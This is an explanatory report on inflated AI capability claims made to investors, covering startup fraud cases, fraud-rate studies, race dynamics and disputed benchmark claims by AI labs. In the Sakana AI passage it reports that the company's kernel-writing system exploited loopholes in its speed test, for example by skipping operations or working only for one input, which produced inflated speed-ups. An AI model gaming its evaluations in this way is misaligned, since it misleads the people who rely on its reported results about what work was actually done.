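# How inflated capability claims in AI fundraising affect the race to build frontier AI

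## What is a capability overclaim, and how could it affect a race?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence need large sums of money long before their products earn enough to pay for them. Much of it comes from investors who buy shares in private companies. Those investors decide partly on what founders tell them about which tasks a system can do, how often it gets them right, and how much human help it needs. Some of these claims are false. It is harder to determine whether the false claims also change how fast and how carefully other companies build the most advanced AI, and "hype" is too vague a term to use in answering that question.

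A *capability overclaim* is a statement that a company's technology can do more, or do it more reliably or with less human help, than it can at the time. An overclaim can be a lie or an honest mistake, such as when a founder misreads test results.

### Five statements from one company

Quaymark, an invented startup, sells software that fills in customs declarations for importers. On the day its founder meets investors, the software completes 40% of declarations on its own, and back-office clerks finish the other 60%.

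| What the founder tells investors | The facts on that day | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| "It completes 95 declarations in 100 with no human help." | It completes 40. | Capability overclaim |
| "By next December it will complete 95 in 100." | Nobody knows yet. | Forecast |
| "This is a revolution in global trade." | No test could settle it. | Vague sales talk |
| "Importers pay us $6 million a year." | They pay $600,000. | Invented revenue |
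| "It learned a new tariff code overnight and now makes fewer errors on it than licensed brokers." | Tests confirm it. | Accurate claim that sounds implausible |

A forecast that turns out wrong is not necessarily an overclaim, because it describes the future. But it also implies some claims about the present, such as that the founder believes it. If the founder adds that a test version already reaches 95 when it doesn't, that statement is an overclaim. It is still an overclaim if Quaymark's software reaches 95 a year later, because the investors paid for something that did not yet exist.

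American courts have had to distinguish checkable claims from vague sales talk, which lawyers call puffery. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a ruling on Upstart, a lender whose AI model assesses borrowers. The court held that nobody could objectively verify the description of the model as a "fairly magical thing". But it found the company's claim that the model had a "significant advantage" over models based on FICO scores, the standard American credit rating, specific enough to check.

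Invented revenue attracts capital much as a capability overclaim does, and the two often occur together. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of lawsuits against startups, distinguishes misstatements about finances, operations, technology and customers. The distinction matters for a race because a false sales figure gives a rival laboratory very little information about what AI can now do, whereas a false automation rate directly misleads it.

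The case in the last row of the table causes the most trouble in AI, because an investor's sense of what is plausible comes from experience that goes out of date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026. At that pace, a sceptic who judges by last year's systems will reject some true claims, so the test of an overclaim has to be what the technology could do on the date of the claim, not how plausible the claim sounded.

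*AI washing* is a narrower term for presenting a product as driven by AI when AI does little or none of the work. Quaymark overclaimed about a real AI product, because its software completed 40 of the 100 declarations. It would have been AI washing if clerks had filled in all 100. Lawyers use the term more broadly. Debevoise's *AI Washing* (2026), a law firm's guide for private-equity investors, applies it to everything from defensible puffery, such as calling basic automation "intelligent", to outright fraud. The guide also includes companies that call a model "proprietary" when they have built it largely on someone else's model.

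Some overclaims also break the law. In securities law, a *material misstatement* is a false statement that a reasonable investor would consider important. Rezan Bilge Nisli writes in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the American rules against such statements apply to private companies as well as listed ones, but that the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, does not routinely review private fundraising documents in advance. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), the cases the Commission has brought concern technology that could not do what the company said, or that did it by undisclosed means such as manual work.

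### How a private AI company raises money

Most of these investors are venture capital firms. They raise money from pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions, and must turn it into profits within the life of the fund, typically ten years. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, trace the basic method to a Boston firm founded in 1946, which scrutinised business plans closely and rejected most of them, invested in stages, and helped oversee the companies it funded.

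Quaymark's founder begins with a pitch, a presentation that usually includes a demonstration. Investors who are still interested then start *due diligence*, the checks they make before investing, such as reading the company's accounts and contracts and calling its customers. *Technical due diligence* tests whether the technology does what the company says. One of its stronger tools is a *held-out test*, a set of tasks that the developer has not seen and could not have trained the system on. An investor who wants to go ahead offers a term sheet, a short document that sets out the amount, the price and the investors' rights, such as board seats. Some checks may come after the term sheet. Lawyers then draw up the contracts, and the investors send the money. This whole process is a *venture round*, and a round of more than $100 million is a *mega-deal*.

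The price sets the company's valuation, and an overclaim benefits existing shareholders by raising it. Suppose investors would value Quaymark at $40 million if they knew the software managed 40 declarations in 100, and at $80 million if they believed it managed 95. The founder wants to raise $20 million. At the lower valuation, the company is worth $60 million after the investment, and the new investors own a third of it. At the higher one, it is worth $100 million, and they own a fifth. The overclaim leaves the existing shareholders with a stake more than 13 percentage points larger. Nisli calls the AI label a "pricing mechanism" for this reason.

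Further rounds follow, usually a year or more apart, which gives investors the chance to stop funding the company. If the software improves from 40 to 70 in the following year, that is real progress, but investors who believed it was already at 95 will see a collapse. The founder then has to admit the overclaim or repeat it. Early investors may not challenge the claim because, as Lerner and Nanda explain, they often lack the capital to fund a company through its later rounds and depend on larger firms to take over. These problems get worse in a *hot market*, when a lot of capital is available for few deals, valuations rise and investors decide quickly.

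### Why founders know more than investors

*Why Do Venture Capital Firms Exist?* (Amit, Brander and Zott, 1998) treats the gap in knowledge between founders and investors as the central fact of the venture capital industry. In its model, a project's revenue depends on its underlying quality and the founder's effort. The founder knows both, but the investor may know neither and cannot work them out afterwards from the results, because luck affects revenue too. A founder therefore has the opportunity and a motive to overstate how likely the product is to work.

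An inflated claim can hurt honest startups as well as the investor who believes it. Imagine ten startups that all report 95 declarations in 100. Five are telling the truth and are worth $80 million each. The other five manage only 40 and are worth $40 million each. An investor who cannot tell them apart should pay no more than the average, $60 million. At that price, every weak company gains $20 million in valuation and every strong one loses as much. Some of the strong founders will then decide not to sell shares, which lowers the average value of the companies still raising money. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

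Amit and colleagues argue that venture capital firms exist because they are better than other investors at choosing and monitoring such projects. The job is still difficult with young companies, which have little track record and few assets to pledge as security. AI makes it harder. A founder can choose which examples to show, a system may do well on test questions because its training data included them, and a declaration completed by a clerk looks the same from the outside as one completed by software. When the product later disappoints, the investor may still not know why. Dyck and colleagues note that with novel, complex technology, the results of deception are hard to tell from those of ordinary technical or commercial risk.

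### Who is racing, and what racing means

Quaymark pays for access to a large model made by a *frontier developer*, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Thousands of companies build on other companies' models in this way, but very few are frontier developers. An overclaim about customs forms misleads people about one application, while an overclaim about a frontier model misleads them about what AI in general can do. It also reaches the competitors whose decisions determine how fast the race moves. The distinction is less clear when a company that builds on another's model claims to have a powerful one of its own.

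*Race dynamics* are how competitors' beliefs about each other's progress affect their choices of speed, spending and caution. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, formally model two firms that observe each other and continually choose how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a possible perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another indefinitely, and argue that the pressure can lead them to spend less on safety than they would prefer. They also concede that being first may not be worth much, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, companies have less reason to hurry when they hear that a rival is ahead.

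Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. Amodei said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A developer would therefore need to exaggerate its progress by only a few months to pass for the leader.

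### Three routes from a claim to a race

An overclaim most obviously affects a race by drawing money and staff to the company that makes it. Investors' money is concentrated enough for a few decisions to matter. Lerner and Nanda found that, among 985 venture firms that had backed American startups, the top 50 raised half of the group's capital between 2014 and 2018. Smaller investors need the large ones to fund later rounds, so they tend to back what the large ones like. A founder who convinces a handful of big firms can therefore shift more money than those firms invest themselves. Engineers often take part of their pay in shares, which gives them reason to join a company whose valuation is rising, although once hired they are well placed to find out whether the claim is true.

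A claim can also affect the race without attracting any investment to the company that makes it, if rivals hear it and change their own plans. A change in one firm's investment caused by what another firm reports about itself is called an *investment spillover*. A rival that believes it has fallen slightly behind may spend more and test less, while one that believes it is far behind may reduce its effort, which is known as the *discouragement effect*.

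Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people hurry when their opponents do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps, gave a larger immediate reward and raised their risk of a setback. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also tended to choose it, though that result was less robust. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. The players were also reacting to their opponents' actual moves, whereas frontier developers know much less about their rivals' progress, because a company may keep its strongest models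 internal for some time before release. This secrecy makes it easier for an inflated claim to mislead rivals.

Staff can connect these two routes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had made them choose it. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. He is describing responsible conduct, and he has a stake in the story, but an engineer who leaves for a rival because of its supposed technical lead would send their old employer the same sort of message.

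The last way overclaims can affect a race is by pushing honest companies to exaggerate. If investors have learned to assume that founders inflate their figures by half, a founder who truthfully reports that the startup's software completes 60 declarations in 100 gets credit for 40. To get credit for 60, the founder has to claim 90. If frontier developers exaggerate for the same reason, each may overestimate the others and speed up its own work in response.

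Competition may not work this way. *Caught up in the AI rat race*, a study of listed companies, contrasts the usual expectation of AI washing with its opposite, "AI hushing", in which firms understate their AI investments to avoid informing competitors. Exaggeration also doesn't necessarily hurt investors. *Competing for Capital*, a theoretical paper on people who compete for scarce funds, concludes that investors can do better with less transparency, because the ability to exaggerate goes together with greater effort and gives investors better projects to choose from. That result covers investors' returns but not the effect on a rival developer that believes the exaggeration.

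### Three candidate answers

Overclaiming may speed up frontier work, either by bringing in capital that would otherwise have stayed out of AI or by frightening frontier developers into spending more and releasing sooner. Even Quaymark could contribute a little, since part of what it raises goes to the frontier developer whose model it rents. If overclaiming does speed up frontier work, inflated claims should be followed by larger shifts in frontier spending or release dates than the true state of the technology would explain.

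Alternatively, overclaiming may divert resources from frontier work and other useful projects. Nisli reports that Matthew Podolsky, then acting US Attorney in Manhattan, said this kind of fraud draws funding away from genuine startups, makes investors distrust real advances and holds back the technology. Dyck and colleagues similarly suggest that deceptive companies may crowd out better ones. Signs of this would be sound companies failing to raise money while an overclaiming competitor succeeded, and skilled engineers working on projects that were never going to work.

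Overclaiming may make little difference to the race. Experienced investors may discount founders' figures by about the right amount, and rivals can test a released product themselves. Real advances may also influence developers far more than false claims do. Amodei attributes the acceleration of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, which would have pushed developers to continue regardless of what anyone said in a pitch.

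More than one of these answers could be true, each for different companies. A customs startup's false automation rate might waste money that a better startup needed, while a frontier developer's inflated test score might lead a competitor to cut its safety testing short. Telling which answer applies requires estimating what investors and rivals would have done if they had heard the true figure, and in most real cases they didn't hear it in time.

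## How often do AI companies mislead investors about their technology?

Nobody has measured how often AI companies make false claims to investors about what their technology can do. Courts see only the cases that someone discovers and thinks worth pursuing, and many of those are about sales figures rather than technology. The most thorough study of fraud in venture-funded startups, *Venture Fraud*, covers all industries and gives no separate rate for AI. It does allow a rough estimate, but this section describes individual cases first to show how different the frauds behind that number can be.

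### Nate: a claim about the technology itself

Nate was an American startup whose shopping app promised to let people skip the checkout page. A customer who wanted sneakers from any online shop would press one button, and Nate's AI would choose the size, fill in the address and card details, and confirm the order. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025), founder Albert Saniger raised over $42 million in Nate's first two main venture rounds by making false statements about that AI.

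In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, federal prosecutors allege that the share of purchases the software completed by itself was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center placed orders by hand. Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. He nevertheless told investors in his pitch materials that Nate could transact "without human intervention", and during their due diligence he said that the AI failed only in certain "edge cases". Quinn Emanuel adds that he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%.

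Prosecutors also allege that Saniger hid Nate's true automation rate within the company by restricting access to the dashboard that displayed it and telling employees that the data was a trade secret. According to Quinn Emanuel's account of the charges, the company gave priority to investors' orders, so an investor who tried the app would have seen it work smoothly. In the fall of 2021, as the holiday season approached, Saniger had his engineers build the kind of "dumb bots" that he had told investors Nate did not use.

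A news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, and the company collapsed a year later. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger, the former CEO, pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first over AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement. The charges are still unproven. Pretrial motions were due in September, and the court had scheduled a conference for November 5.

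If prosecutors are right, Nate's case involved both a capability overclaim and AI washing, even though software that shops on its own sounds much more plausible now than it did in 2019.

### Joonko and Builder.ai: mostly about sales

Joonko sold recruitment software that supposedly used AI to find job candidates from underrepresented groups. The SEC (2024) alleged that its founder, Ilit Raz, defrauded investors of at least $21 million. It said Raz told them that Joonko had more than 100 customers, including Fortune 500 companies, over $1 million in revenue and more than 100,000 active candidates, and gave them invented client testimonials. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the total higher, at about $27 million, with about $10 million from a round in June 2021 and $17 million from another in June 2022 (*Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company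 Charged With Securities Fraud*, 2024).

The fraud came to light because one investor became suspicious of Joonko's performance in 2023 and asked for bank statements. In April, ten months after the second funding round closed, Raz sent a forged statement showing an average balance of over $5 million. The account actually held millions less. Five days later, she sent purchase orders, many of them fictitious, with forged signatures. The investor confronted her in mid-2023 and, according to the SEC, she admitted to the forgeries and to lying about revenue and customers.

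Joonko filed for bankruptcy in May 2024, with $4.25 million left to distribute to investors. Just over a year later, the bankruptcy court approved a settlement under which the company paid its former chief executive, Ilit Raz, $500,000, according to *Joonko to pay $500,000 to ex-CEO Ilit Raz*, from the Israeli news site CTech. The settlement left the fraud cases open. *Joonko*, CTech's timeline of its coverage, records in September 2026 that Raz had pleaded guilty to securities fraud and faced up to 20 years in prison.

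Joonko often appears in lists of AI-washing cases, but its technology played a small part in the charges. Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, compared the SEC's civil complaint with the criminal indictment. The complaint cited claims about the product, such as its use of "seven different AI algorithms", and stated that investors had considered the technology important. The indictment mentioned no specific claim about the AI. The guilty plea therefore provides little evidence about how well Joonko's software matched candidates to jobs.

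Builder.ai founder Sachin Dev Duggal raised over half a billion dollars by promising that AI would make it easy to build an app, according to *Inside the collapse of Microsoft-backed UK tech unicorn Builder.ai* (Heal and Smith, 2025). Investors valued the London company at about $1.5 billion in its last funding round.

Jungle Ventures, an investor in Builder.ai, put one of its own executives in charge of the company in February 2025, and he brought in an independent auditor. According to DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping*, the audit put 2024 revenue at around $50 million, far below what the company had reported earlier. The Edge Singapore reported that the gap was one reason lenders seized most of Builder.ai's cash, and the company collapsed within months.

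In round-tripping, two companies pay each other similar amounts so that both can report sales. Press reports alleged that Builder.ai had done this with VerSe, an Indian media company. VerSe's co-founder, Umang Bedi, called the allegations "baseless and false" in Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings*. Builder.ai and its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, had also denied misreporting, according to NeuronFeed's *Builder.ai founder Sachin Dev Duggal named in Indian money laundering complaint*.

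As part of a US investigation into Builder.ai's accounts, FBI officers served its former finance chief with a subpoena in August 2025 for his communications with the auditor, according to Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025). *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India* (Coyle and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported separate allegations that the founder, Duggal, had received millions of dollars in laundered funds. It also mentioned claims that Builder.ai exaggerated its performance, but these investigations concern money and had produced no reported conviction by April 2026.

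### What other AI cases add

Several other prosecutions of people who ran AI companies also concern the companies' finances. In *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024), the same New York prosecutors accuse the founder of AllHere Education of inflating the company's financial results. In April 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn indicted an executive named Chidambaran over the finances of a company that claimed to automate business tasks with AI.

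The case of Kubient, an advertising technology firm, involved both AI claims and accounting. Kubient sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect when programs, rather than people, were viewing ads. It claimed in its public offering documents that KAI had prevented about 300% more ad fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analyzed no real data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a criminal case that prosecutors described as accounting fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

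In August 2026, a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman of deceiving investors in his cryptocurrency startup, Block Bits, by telling them that its automatic trading platform was up and running, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. His co-founder testified against him. The claim was not about AI, but the trial was the closest thing to a courtroom test of an AI capability claim that year. As with Nate, an investor could not easily see whether the software did what the founder said.

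| Company | Alleged falsehoods about technology | Alleged falsehoods about customers or money | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | AI completed purchases without people | Not the main issue | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| Joonko | Some, in the civil complaint | Invented customers, revenue and bank records | Founder pleaded guilty |
| Builder.ai | Press reports of exaggerated performance | Inflated sales | Investigations; founder denies misreporting |
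| Kubient | Invented test results | Accounting fraud | Former chief executive pleaded guilty |
| AllHere | None in the charges announced | Inflated financial results | Prosecutors charged the founder in 2024 |

The table probably understates the share of false claims that concern technology, because these are harder to check than financial claims. An investor who doubts a sales figure can ask for a bank statement, and a forged one is strong evidence of fraud, but checking an automation rate requires access to the system or to someone who works on it.

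### The 40% figure from 2019

Another statistic seems to suggest that deception is very common. In 2019, the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European companies regarded as AI startups and found no evidence of AI in about 40% of them.

Outsiders, such as compilers of startup lists, had applied the AI label to many of these companies, so the figure does not mean that 40% of the founders had lied. A firm that sold ordinary scheduling software could have counted toward the 40% without ever mentioning AI to an investor. Founders had little reason to correct a flattering mistake, but failing to correct a database is very different from telling an investor that software completes 95% of orders. MMC also assessed the companies from outside, so it could have missed AI that a company used but did not describe.

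The MMC survey is also a poor guide to the present because AI has become much easier to adopt. A startup in 2019 often had to build its own models, but it can now rent access to a powerful one and add AI to its product in an afternoon. In *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, Weiner (2026), a securities lawyer, observes that investors in many disputes now argue about whether the AI improves the business as much as the company suggested, rather than whether it exists. A repeat of the survey today could find AI in nearly every company and still miss many overclaims.

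### A detected rate of just under 2%

To estimate how common fraud is among venture-backed startups, Dyck and colleagues matched a database of American startups founded since 2000 against allegations in SEC actions, criminal cases, shareholder class actions, other lawsuits, and news reports. They found 614 startups whose founders had been accused of misleading people in a way that mattered. The median company had raised $47 million by the time the alleged fraud came to light.

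These cases are accusations, and not all of them were proven. Of the 614, 512 ended in a penalty, a settlement or some other result that the researchers count as enforcement. Another 85 were lawsuits that courts dismissed or plaintiffs withdrew, and 17 were allegations or investigations in the press. The researchers kept the dismissed suits because courts often reject them on procedural grounds without ruling on whether the founder lied. One judge, for instance, sent a dispute to private arbitration because the investors' contracts required it. Leaving these cases out doesn't change the main patterns. The total differs between versions of the study; 614 is the count from February 2026.

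Dyck and colleagues found that 1.85% of startups that had raised at least $10 million had been involved in a detected fraud at some point. The share committing a fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. The researchers doubt that this increase reflects more aggressive policing rather than more dishonesty, because fraud rates fell over the same period among companies owned by private-equity funds, which regulators probably watch about as closely as startups, and did not rise among listed companies.

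The study also compared companies that had recently listed on the stock market, all of which face close scrutiny. Between 2002 and 2023, shareholders brought class actions covering the first two years after listing against 8.6% of venture-backed companies and 3.4% of the others. Adjusting for industry, size and growth narrowed the gap to 4.4 percentage points. The remaining gap came almost entirely from the years after 2012, which suggests that something about venture funding had changed.

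Most of the alleged frauds involved false financial information. In the SEC cases, 70% did, and 24% involved false claims about products, with some involving both. In the other lawsuits, the figures were 58% and 22%. If about a quarter of detected frauds were about products, roughly 4 in every 1,000 startups that raised $10 million or more had a detected fraud of this kind. This estimate covers startups in general, including those making blood tests and medical devices as well as software, so the rate for AI startups could be higher or lower.

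The true rate must be higher because the data exclude undiscovered fraud, but how much higher is guesswork. If lawsuits and journalists exposed only one product fraud in five, the rate would be about 2%. That figure would still exclude honest mistakes, since fraud normally requires intent, and minor exaggerations that don't cost investors enough to justify a lawsuit.

The data also end too early to capture the present AI boom. The researchers searched for lawsuits up to 2023, only a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the average fraud in their SEC cases lasted 28 months. An AI company that began misleading investors in 2023 would often not have been caught by the end of the study.

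### Boards, crowded shareholder lists and hot markets

How AI companies raised their money may affect whether their fraud rate is higher or lower than average. Dyck and colleagues followed 78,852 startups year by year to find out what distinguished companies shortly before they began a fraud. In a typical year, about 7 in 10,000 started a fraud that was later detected.

The chance was 88% higher where founders controlled the board, meaning that founders and executives held more than half the seats, or exactly half while investors held fewer. A board can dismiss a chief executive or insist on seeing an internal dashboard, but this is harder when the chief executive and their allies have the majority. The pattern also held when the researchers compared years with and without a founder-controlled board at the same company, which suggests it doesn't simply reflect the kind of founder who demands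 control. They still describe it as a correlation, because founders often win control when a company is growing fast and investors are eager, and those conditions could themselves encourage fraud.

Fraud was also more likely at companies with more shareholders, with each additional investor associated with an 8.4% higher likelihood. Someone who owns 2% of a company has little reason to pay for a thorough investigation when the other shareholders would receive most of the benefit. Together, these features of ownership and control predicted fraud far better than the founders' age, sex, education or experience. Solo founders were somewhat more likely to commit fraud, perhaps because nobody else in charge could object.

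Dyck and colleagues also found that startups that first raised venture money in hotter markets were more likely to commit a detected fraud later, by 27% for a one-standard-deviation increase in market heat. They measured heat by the average valuation multiple of early deals in the same industry and year, which is roughly the price investors put on companies relative to the money raised. Across the whole market, fraud followed valuations with a delay of two to three years.

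High valuations might not cause the fraud, since an exciting new technology could attract both investors and fraudsters. To account for this, the researchers looked at how much money had gone into buyout funds, which purchase established companies, in the previous three years. Pension funds and other institutions tend to decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so when buyout funds raise more money, venture funds usually do too. Startups can then raise money more easily for reasons that should be unrelated to their honesty. When the researchers used only the variation linked to buyout fundraising, the estimated effect was much larger, at 139%. Its exact size depends on the assumption that buyout money has no other connection to startup fraud, which could be false if general optimism about an industry affects both. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because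 startups that first raised money in hot markets also later had more investors and more founder-friendly contracts.

AI startups that first raised money in the boom years after 2023 fit this description well. If the usual delay holds, many of the frauds among them would not yet have led to a court case.

### Accused founders keep raising money

Being accused of lying seems to have little effect on founders' later careers, which weakens one deterrent to lying. Dyck and colleagues matched each accused founder with one nobody had accused who was similar in experience, industry, education, sex and age. Over the next six years, the accused founders launched an average of 0.017 more new venture-funded startups than their counterparts, which is practically no difference.

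The researchers conclude that the venture market does not discipline fraudulent founders. The result may partly reflect founders who did nothing wrong and whom investors were right to fund again. But most of the cases ended in a penalty or settlement, so one would expect accusations to have at least some effect on later funding, on average. Prison does stop people from founding companies, but few founders in the sample were imprisoned. If founders can expect new funding even after an accusation, most of the deterrence has to come from the law.

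### What the law can reach

American anti-fraud rules cover private sales of shares, but they are normally enforced only after the money has changed hands. According to Dyck and colleagues, a prosecutor or investor usually has to prove that a statement was misleading and important, that the investor relied on it, and that the person who made it meant to deceive. Startups that sell shares privately are supposed to notify the regulator on a short form called Form D, but many do not file it. Dyck and colleagues found more fraud among companies with such gaps in their public information.

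The rules do not cover puffery, such as Upstart's talk of a "fairly magical" model. Saniger's remarks to investors included both puffery and specific claims. A court might dismiss "an intelligent machine" as puffery, but an investor could have checked a success rate of 93% to 97%, or the claim that the app worked without people. A founder who wants to exaggerate safely therefore has a reason to stay vague, although vague claims are also less likely to convince a careful investor or alarm a rival.

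The SEC was using these rules against false technology claims long before the AI boom. Theranos raised more than $700 million by claiming that its device could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops of blood, when it could run only a small number of them. Nikola, an electric truck maker, released a video in which a prototype appeared to drive along a road but was rolling downhill. The company agreed to pay $125 million. Its founder, Trevor Milton, also faced criminal charges over the same conduct and received a presidential pardon in March 2025.

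AI cases have so far done little to establish how much exaggeration the law allows. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled charges that they had falsely advertised their use of AI. They paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying wrongdoing, so no judge had to rule on the question. Quinn Emanuel considers the Saniger case important for this reason. A verdict would be the first to show whether these arguments succeed when a defendant contests them.

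Investors in private companies can also sue, but they generally have to do so one by one. When a listed company lies, American courts presume that anyone who bought its shares relied on the lie, because the market price reflected it. This allows thousands of shareholders to bring a single class action. A court refused to apply the presumption to Theranos because private shares have no such market price. Without the presumption, each investor in a private startup must show that they personally believed the false statement.

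Counts of class actions are a poor measure of what startups do, because almost all class actions of this type are against listed companies. Weiner cites data from the consulting firm Secretariat showing 51 class actions related to AI over the previous five years, most of which alleged that a company had overstated its AI capabilities. Listed companies also attract short sellers, who profit when a share price falls and so have a reason to look for exaggerations. In early 2024, a short seller accused the data company Innodata of overstating the role of AI in its business. The share price fell 30% and a class action followed. Nobody has a similar incentive to investigate a private company such as Nate.

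A frontier developer loses some of this protection when it files to sell shares to the public. It has to publish a registration statement, a detailed document about its business and risks, which SEC staff can examine before the sale. If the document contains a material misstatement, people who buy the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Leaving out something important can also be grounds for a suit. Investors in GoHealth, an insurance marketplace, sued over its 2020 share offering partly because the company had allegedly not disclosed internal projections of worsening results. The case settled for $29.25 million. An AI developer would face a similar risk if an internal evaluation contradicted the claims about its models in its registration statement.

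## Have the leading laboratories overstated what their models can do?

AI developers make most claims about their models in launch posts, in interviews and on social media, rather than in registration statements. Outsiders can often test these claims. The five below all attracted wide attention, and enough time has passed to see how each turned out.

| Date | Claim | Outcome | Company's funding |
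|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | HyperWrite: Reflection 70B is the world's top open-source model | Founder apologized five days later | Startup; unclear whether it was raising money |
| February 2025 | Sakana AI: its system makes AI code 10 to 100 times faster | Company withdrew the figures within days | Startup that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Anthropic's own code passed 90% about a year late | Private, dependent on investors |
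| April 2025 | Meta: Llama 4 Maverick offers top value, with a chat version scoring 1417 on a public leaderboard | The version Meta released ranked 32nd | Listed company with large advertising profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI executive: GPT-5 solved ten unsolved mathematics problems | Executive deleted the post | Private, dependent on investors |

None of the five statements was part of a share offering, but Sakana, OpenAI and Anthropic had an ongoing reason to impress investors because they needed outside money to keep operating.

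### Two startups with faulty test results

Matt Shumer, chief executive of HyperWrite, which sells an AI writing assistant, wrote when the company launched Reflection 70B that the model "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested" and "clobbers" Llama 3.1 405B, according to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. Reflection was a retrained version of a smaller Llama model, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world*, so Shumer was claiming that retraining had made it outperform a model nearly six times its size.

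Outside testers could not reproduce the scores, and some people accused Shumer of fraud. "I got ahead of myself," he wrote. He later admitted that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). He had credited the model's rapid training to data from a startup called Glaive, and VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* noted that he disclosed only later that he had invested what he called a small amount in the company.

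Sakana AI, a Japanese startup backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed that its system could automatically write much faster kernels, the short programs that tell a graphics chip how to carry out a single operation (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Training a large model means running kernels over and over, so faster ones save a lot of money.

One user found that Sakana's system made the work three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a bug in the code and said Sakana should have stopped to think when two runs of its speed test gave wildly different results. Sakana then admitted that its AI had exploited loopholes in the test and apologized for the oversight.

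Sakana's researchers later measured the effect of the loopholes. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that a revised system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 standard tasks, but only 1.49 times after they removed the flawed tasks. Some kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster because the test allowed tricks such as skipping operations or working only for one particular input. On a stricter test, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than the standard code. Sakana's system did speed up some code, but by far less than the company had announced.

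Neither startup was a frontier developer. Meta and OpenAI were, and their claims failed for a different reason.

### Meta's special model and OpenAI's ten problems

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Meta's launch text for Llama 4, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, cited a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which put it second on the leaderboard. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

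The leaderboard's organizers said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not forbid customized versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the score did not apply to the model it was giving away. Some of the customized version's appeal came from the length and formatting of its answers. It fell to fifth place when the site adjusted for them, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

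Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms to start his own company, but his account fits what outsiders had already found. The case shows that a company may exaggerate even when it doesn't need investors' money, since a high ranking also attracts users and staff.

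An OpenAI executive misstated a colleague's accurate claim about GPT-5. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős people have solved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice president in charge of its science work, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

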